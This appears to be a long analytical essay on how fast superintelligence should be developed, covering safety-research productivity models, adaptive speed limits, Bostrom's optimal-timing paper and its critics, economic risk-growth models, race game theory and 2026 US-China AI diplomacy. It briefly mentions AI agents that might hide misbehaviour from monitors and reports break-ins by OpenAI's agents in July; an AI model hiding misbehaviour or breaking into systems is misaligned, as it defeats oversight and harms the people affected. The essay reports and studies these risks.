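The figure of 2.9 months per halving comes from a guess, the AI Futures Project's example in which regulation cuts the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction.

A month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months reduce H from 1.39 to 0.49, and the danger during the pause raises it to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability. At this rate, H halves every eight months, before counting the danger during the pause. Putting all compute into safety gives researchers 20 times as much of it, but Gan assumes that they then learn only 2.7 times as fast, which shortens the halving time to 2.9 months.

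Gan assumes that extra time makes AI safer, so the calculation can't show that it does. It shows what follows if the assumption is right and how wrong the assumption can be before the promises fail. Gan says that the inputs are judgments and that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The starting figure of 75 percent matters less, because starting from 25, 10 or 5 percent leaves the required productivity unchanged as long as the government lowers the ceiling in proportion.

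Researchers could begin to measure how productive safety research is. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which AI agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones. If safety researchers changed how a company trained its models and incidents then became rarer, that would be some evidence that the research worked. But it would be hard to estimate from this how much the chance of catastrophe had fallen, especially if models learned to hide their misbehaviour.

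### If safety research achieves little

Since we don't know how productive research will be, a good rule should still help if research achieves little. Gan compared several rules under ten sets of assumptions. In one, research was only a quarter as productive. In others, half the knowledge faded, or danger continued after the takeoff period. Each rule delayed development by up to a year, and full speed always carried a 75 percent risk.

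| Rule | Change in risk, worst case | Change in risk, best case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 6 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Lag before a new model may help with research | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
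| Ceiling on monthly risk | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

A one-year pause in development lowers the risk much more if the compute goes to safety research than if it goes to serving customers. Without safety research, a pause loses most of its value. This is a weakness of the AI Futures Project's emergency pause, which would use all compute to serve customers. The project would like to include safety research but thinks this would make the pause harder to enforce.

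The lag and the ceiling are gambles because they slow the laboratory most near the end of the takeoff period, when its models are most dangerous to keep running. The extra months can help a great deal if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, as the AI Futures Project expects. If the research stays weak, they mostly add danger. The ceiling, which the project prefers, has both the best and the worst results in the table.

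If research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points and the lag would raise it by 17. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by nearly 5 points, because the overhang would let the laboratory move quickly through the stages at which its models are most dangerous to run. But Gan assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. People who worry about overhang expect that it does, so this result won't reassure them.

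### Limits that move with the evidence

A government can adjust the pace of AI development over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology will turn out to be good or harmful. People can learn about it by developing it further, which they can't undo, or by waiting, which postpones any benefits. The company developing it knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to go ahead, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

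They recommend an adaptive speed limit. For each date, the regulator sets the limit at how far it would develop the technology itself, using only the information it has at the time. The company may go slower without penalty, but never faster. As new evidence arrives, the regulator raises the limit or keeps it the same.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive limit, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. This is because the company wants to go faster than society does, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has good reason to be careful, and everyone benefits from its caution. Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects the rule to change can act in ways that influence the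 new one.

The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. But Koh and Sanguanmoo, like Gan, have to assume a rate at which this happens, and they don't estimate it. They show what kind of limit to use, but not how high to set it. A regulator who expected little danger would let the company go nearly as fast as it liked, while one who feared the worst would impose a pause by setting the limit at zero.

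An adaptive limit also depends on the regulator having good information. In the July incident, important evidence didn't reach the right people even inside OpenAI. A regulator who relied on the company's published reports would have learned of the danger even later. The strongest practical case for an adaptive limit therefore includes something like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

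## What does delay cost, and whom

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might learn to cure. So even if extra time makes AI safer, some people will die waiting. Critics of the AI companies have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to a risky heart operation, because a patient who refuses surgery will die of the disease anyway.

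Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive today. This person-affecting view counts gains and losses only to people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later. Counting them can change the best launch date by decades.

### Why a 97 percent risk can look worth taking

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. For someone who wants to live as long as possible, launching is better if the chance of surviving it, multiplied by life expectancy afterwards, exceeds life expectancy now.

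He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

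(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97.1%

A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. Suppose one person in a hundred lived another 1,400 years and everyone else another 40. The average would be 54 years and the limit would fall to 25 percent, but 99 people in a hundred would be taking that risk without gaining any extra years.

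### Adding safety progress, discounting and quality of life

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Each year of waiting also costs the average person a 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of dying before the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(d − a) / (d + r)

where d is the yearly death rate now, a is the death rate afterwards and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Very fast and very slow research both favour a short wait. Fast research soon finishes the job, while slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

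Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives:

- **Discounting.** People may care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at present value and a life of 40 years is worth about 18.
- **Quality of life.** Life after a successful launch might be twice as good as life now, which makes waiting more expensive.
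- **Diminishing value.** An extra year may matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which doubling the total multiplies its value by about 1.67.

Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The second column follows from Bostrom's formulas, and the waits are his own results.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, if the only alternative is never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
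| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| With diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes don't overturn the basic result that the best waits are usually modest. This is true if safety research is reasonably productive, but in the last column, discounting alone changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so we don't know which column applies.

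Bostrom's allowance for diminishing value is also small. Someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40 percent chance of dying immediately in exchange for doubling the value of the rest of their life. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50 percent chance on those terms, and most people would probably refuse 40 percent too.

### Hurrying first and pausing last

So far, the model has covered only the case where a superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom next distinguishes between the time before developers have such a system and any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can test the real system and get its help, and then to slow as they run out of easy problems.

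In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. Research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so it is down to 30 percent by the time the system exists. The research then speeds up, and the risk falls to 21 percent in less than four months and to 15 percent a year after that. Another year of waiting would lower the risk by only about 1.5 percentage points, while the average person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that year. The best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years.

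If people could also choose how soon to build the system, they would often do best to build it quickly. Bostrom describes building fast and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 20 percent in the same scenario, the best plan would be to have the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

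The burst of safety progress is an assumption, and in the model hurrying adds danger only by leaving less time for research. MIRI would dispute both. Bostrom also thinks the leading developer today is a small number of months ahead, so it could hurry alone but probably couldn't pause for 1.3 years alone.

Using tests to decide when to launch would be better than a fixed pause, but only if developers act on the results. Bostrom models a case where nobody knows a system's risk in advance, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because safer systems keep passing, although the average risk at launch rises slightly.

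Bostrom also prefers a late pause because an early one could do harm. If nothing went wrong, people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it. A strictly enforced global ban could lead towards totalitarian rule, and a weakly enforced one would leave development to the least cooperative countries. He also worries about overhang.

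A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who is determined to get into cold water, but not yet. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and most of it applies to badly designed pauses. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

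### The old, the ill and the young

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and ill are also less able to wait for better odds.

Bostrom considers one version with the opposite implication, in which a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The old would then gain little from a cure for ageing, while the young could lose most of a normal life. He rejects this view, arguing that people probably hold it only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would have given up no more than a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that the patients still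 valued their lives, but it weakens his claim that the old and ill have little to lose.

In Bostrom's formula, the best launch date for a person depends heavily on how long they expect to live. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom doesn't calculate how giving priority to the worse off would change the launch date.

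These figures are based on a constant annual chance of dying, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 2.5 percent a year, about 205 million people would die annually, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are not yet old. With the real death rate in the simplest version of the formula, the best wait for a 20 percent risk rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of today's population. This seriously weakens the case for haste, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

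The difference is even bigger for the young. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, people would die at the rate healthy 20-year-olds do today. Launching this year instead of in five years would therefore hardly change a healthy 20-year-old's chance of surviving those five years, except by adding the risk of the launch itself.

### When future people count

Bostrom became well known for nearly the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible, not as fast as possible. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the impersonal view, on which a mature civilisation could support an immense number of happy lives across the reachable universe. He reached this conclusion even though every year of delay means that some of those people never live.

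Suppose a good future would last a billion years, and extinction would lose all of it. Each year of delay would lose a billionth of that future, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls a similar claim from 2013, when Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he would be very uneasy if politicians took that figure literally. He is now even more worried that they will act on the 2026 paper.

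The next table compares different views on whose interests count. The risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Every row uses the simplest version of Bostrom's model, which has constant death rates.

| Whose interests count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone with 10 years left to live | None | 20% |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 8 months | 19% |
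| Someone with 60 years left | 4 years | 13% |
| The average person, giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity as a whole, if other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 29 years | 1% |

The fourth row comes from another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who reproduced Bostrom's model and let people make a modest sacrifice, expecting to live about 1,000 more years instead of 1,120. The last row replaces a person's annual chance of dying with humanity's annual chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's concern about existing dangers still matters, but it justifies much less haste than ordinary mortality does.

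Readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One who favours the person-affecting view pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Both can be right, because people may care much less about distant generations than about their parents and still be unwilling to lose those generations altogether. In the table, even a small concern for the future adds a decade.

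### How much risk growth is worth

Superintelligence could also make people richer, and economists have asked how much danger that would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines that AI makes consumption grow by about 10 percent a year. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Jones teaches, AI in the model also has a 1 percent chance of ending the world in each year of use. Society in this model chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off.

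The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. In the simplest case, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run AI for 40 years, according to Markus Academy's (2023) notes on a talk by Jones. Consumption would by then be 55 times as high, and there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died.

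If each doubling adds less than the one before, well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's model, a year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary for non-economists, puts the ceiling at 7 or 6.5, depending on the curvature. Even unlimited wealth could then make a year of life at most a sixth better. Solving the model for all three cases gives these results:

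| How extra consumption loses value | Value of a year of life with unlimited wealth (today: 6) | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Accepted risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log utility | No limit | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 7 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

The acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe is therefore far lower if the rich gain little from becoming richer, but it rises again if AI also lengthens lives. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. Another 40 healthy years could be worth as much to a person as the first 40, whereas a tenth car adds little. Someone who thinks only of their own survival also has no reason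 to prefer dying of cancer to dying in an AI catastrophe. On an impersonal view the two are very different, because cancer doesn't prevent future generations from being born.

In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much people should pay to reduce the danger from AI. American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

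He concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, or about $300 billion in the United States, could be justified even if future generations were given no weight. His two papers are compatible, because someone can accept a large risk for a longer life and still pay a lot to reduce that risk. The spending would be worthwhile only if it made AI safer, but the result shows that a person-affecting view doesn't necessarily justify neglecting safety.

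### Who may accept the gamble

In footnote 21, Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A reader noticed that this makes a 97 percent chance that everyone dies equivalent to killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it probably leaves nobody to have children.

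Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and the later models add other considerations. He also thought that killing a random group of people might be morally different from letting technology progress, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The first part of the reply is fair, but the objection still applies to the model with safety progress, in which launching at a 32 percent risk can be the recommended choice. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is more convincing for a government that declines to ban AI than for a company that launches it despite knowing the risk.

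Consent is another problem for the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Häggström thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step, and calls Bostrom's silence about this "shockingly elitist". Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that in Bostrom's version a utilitarian planner decides and the patient's wishes don't count.

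Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does decide, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the choice. He added that the real decision will probably not come from an especially legitimate process. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may act on the result. Even a vote would not be quite like a patient's consent, because older voters could commit younger ones to a gamble that was against their interests.

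Kulveit and Häggström also think the model leaves out much of what people want. Parents want their children to have happy lives, and many people want the world to continue after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but expects it to roughly cancel out, because people who want more time for their grandchildren may also want a quick cure for their grandparents. This argument works for living relatives, but not for descendants who haven't been born.

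Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that if anyone objects to the call for speed, Bostrom can say he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Kulveit similarly expects people to quote the paper for the surgery comparison and a vague sense that faster is better. Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view on its own, but would give it some votes in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share the decision. The paper does state its limits, but Häggström and Kulveit have a point about its likely influence, because Bostrom published the half of the analysis that favours speed and left the impersonal half for later.

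### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for haste is weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. If better medicine halved the death rate in Bostrom's simplest model, the best wait would rise from eight months to six and a half years. This assumes that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom accepts the principle, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it could be much safer.

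A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in ageing research is. Bostrom replied that this research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He treats this as another reason to pause as late as possible, when the AI available for medical research would be most capable.

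He also doubts that such AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But treatments designed by a superintelligence could face the same delays, and in his model the death rate falls on the day of launch.

The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on what people are allowed to do with AI in the meantime. The MIRI draft would keep drug discovery legal but stop general models from improving. Under Plan A, AI as good as the top human experts would work on medicine for years before anyone built a superintelligence. If that AI could cure most major diseases, as Amodei expects, far fewer people would die waiting for superintelligence than Bostrom's comparison with untreated heart disease suggests.

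## Would rivals hold back

The most common objection to a pause, or to a speed limit that binds only one country, is that rivals would carry on. Supporters of restraint reply that rivals don't want a catastrophe either. Economists and philosophers have tried to settle the question with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

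Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, imagine two equally capable countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and, in the harshest version, the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control, both countries lose an amount C. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Each country has a 50 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, but if only one races, it has an 82 percent chance.

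The table shows what one country gets on average for three values of C.

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say competition makes restraint impossible usually have something like it in mind.

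At C = 5, each country does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. At C = 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races. The pattern of best replies changes at C = 1.6 and again at C = 8.9, and both thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Mutual restraint is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
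| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the first table | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing alone gives a 68% chance of winning, not 82% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 1% risk, not 15% | 38 | 171 |
| Racing carries a 50% risk | 0 | 0.7 |

Whether rivals would hold back depends most on the estimated risk that superintelligence causes a catastrophe. If the risk is 90 percent or more, as MIRI's leaders expect, a country should pause whatever its rival does, even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing the race. If the risk is 1 percent, a catastrophe has to be 38 times as bad as winning is good for restraint to even be stable. So people who disagree about whether rivals would hold back often disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

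Two assumptions make restraint look easier than it probably is. The first is that pausing removes all the risk. The second is that countries that pause can still reach superintelligence, so if two countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely. A pause like that is closer to careful development than to the decades-long halt in MIRI's draft treaty. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, though anyone can put other numbers into their formula.

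Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to countries' self-interest than people assume, because concern about AI is growing. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Public concern changes countries' incentives only if it changes what leaders believe or what voters will punish them for.

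### Why close races are the most dangerous

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives much gloomier results. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down in proportion. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team winning safely is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other.

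Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by keeping its own safety just below s − 0.3, which gives it an average payoff of just under s − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower stays behind only if the second payoff is at least as large as the first, so the leader must keep its safety at or below 0.3/e to stay ahead. If the teams are complete enemies (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the chance is 40 percent. With no lead, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

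More information raises the risk of disaster in this model. Suppose two teams are complete enemies, with abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both abilities, the average chance is 67 percent, because teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety the most.

The pessimistic prediction comes largely from the assumption that disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. A team facing such an enemy loses nothing by risking disaster. Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be worse than defeat, which makes restraint possible in their version. The first assumption isn't absurd, since the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" ranked defeat below death, but a government would have to hold that view quite firmly to behave as the original model predicts.

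### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call strategic worlds. In "preemption" both countries race, and in "safe harmony" both pause. In "trust", either outcome is stable. The fourth, "subversion", arises only when one country is ahead. The leader is so likely to win that it prefers to do so safely, but the follower sees a chance to overtake while the leader is being careful.

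Imagine a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 percent. With the other numbers as in the first table, the outcomes are:

- C below 1.4: both race
- C from 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races
- C above 3.6: both pause

Between equals, a mutual pause was the only stable outcome above 8.9, so a large lead makes restraint easier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead also lets the leader take more care. These results support the idea of building a lead and using it to improve safety, but they assume that the leader will use it that way.

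### Restraint backed by the threat of a race

The models so far let each side choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI does at full speed. Whenever the stronger company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Apart from this risk, they care only about money, and each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

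As an invented example, suppose that developing AI at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent. Safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can, so AI development must go at half speed for safety knowledge to keep up. If both companies slow down, each gives up half of its 10 percent net growth, or 5 percent a year. A company that slows down alone gives up half of 40 percent, or 20 percent a year. The two cutoffs are therefore 5 and 20 percent.

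| Yearly hazard while AI is ahead of safety knowledge | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 5% to 20% | Both racing and keeping pace with safety |
| Above 20% | Keeping pace with safety, but not endless racing |

Below 5 percent, both companies prefer to race. The public might not, since it could lose far more in a disaster than two companies' profits.

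Between the cutoffs, both companies would rather keep pace with safety, and each can hold the other to it by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, two companies that are already racing can get stuck. Neither gains by slowing down alone, although both would gain by slowing down together. Restraint is therefore possible despite competition, but wanting it isn't enough. Somebody has to change what the companies expect of each other, which is roughly what the employees who signed July's letter were asking the government to do.

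In the restrained outcome, the leader gives up its lead, because it slows down while the follower continues at full speed until the two are level. They then proceed together. A leader whose AI is too far ahead of safety knowledge doesn't slow down at all, because it would have to wait too long. Anyone who thinks alignment research is already years behind therefore has little reason to be reassured by this model.

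Hidden progress also weakens restraint. If the companies in the example discount future profits by 20 percent a year and the hazard is 6 percent, cheating is profitable if it can stay secret for more than about five months. Information about rivals' progress therefore helps in this model, whereas it did harm in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in that paper choose only once, so they can use what they learn to decide when to gamble but not to punish a cheat. Companies and governments respond to each other, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

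The result depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps advancing whatever the companies do, and that keeping pace with it carries no risk. If that knowledge hardly advanced, companies keeping pace with it would hardly advance either, and the cutoffs would rise to almost 10 and 40 percent. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But governments want more than profit, and one that feared permanent subordination might keep racing at a level of risk that would stop a company.

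### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, or about a year if China had nothing new to copy. That lead looks small beside the gap in hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites can't establish the overall ratio between the countries, but it suggests that China would struggle to win by building more.

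Opponents of slowing down tend to point out that the American lead is short, and that a lead of half a year would disappear during almost any pause long enough to matter. Supporters of restraint argue that a rival with much less computing power can't quickly turn an American delay into a decisive victory, and has good reason to accept a tie.

Trump draws a different conclusion from a large lead. In September he said he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. His reasoning makes sense if cooperation means handing over technology, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a mutual limit on the pace of development, which would leave the United States in front for as long as both sides kept to it. If the lead really is large, slowing down is also less risky for the United States.

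The two estimates are compatible because Chinese companies can copy methods much faster than they can acquire chips. The lead in months should grow if training comes to depend more on computing power, and shrink if better methods keep cutting the computation that developers need.

### A hotline, but no speed limit

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In May they agreed in Beijing to build "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the meeting made their discussion of AI more pragmatic.

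At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have had to report July's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

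Trump ruled out going further on 26 September, the day after the White House published the summit's results. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to "hoaxes". He also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. By 2 October, according to The Star, he had also rejected joint safety work.

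Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more willing to cooperate. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him telling a New York audience on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Nine days later, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described talks in Shenzhen at which Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

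These agreements may make a misunderstanding less likely to become a war, and channels like this can later be used for more ambitious proposals. None of them slows AI development. They help the two sides trust each other, but in the models trust matters only if both already prefer mutual restraint to racing, and Trump says he doesn't.

China's leaders sound more supportive of restraint. Xi said at the White House that AI should stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and he repeated the call in Shenzhen. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York event as Bessent. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that Xie wanted cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship and to expand in trade, technology and culture. His reported remarks were general and included no commitment on the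 pace of AI.

Supporting restraint is also easy for the country that is behind, since any limit on the leader helps it catch up. Before the September summit, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times. China's sincerity is hard to judge until the United States offers a limit that would require China to give something up too.

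### The dangers of the race itself

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that by racing, the United States might lose the race, start a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. These dangers count against the view that racing is the cautious choice because it at least protects a country from falling behind.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American companies and officials have constructed almost all of this story. They add that the US government doesn't consistently act as if it believes the story, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Critics of a moratorium point out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than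 $53 billion. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret. But if China isn't racing yet, an American sprint could persuade it to start.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster automation of weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand". AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. And if one side feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might attack while it still could. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that believed its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

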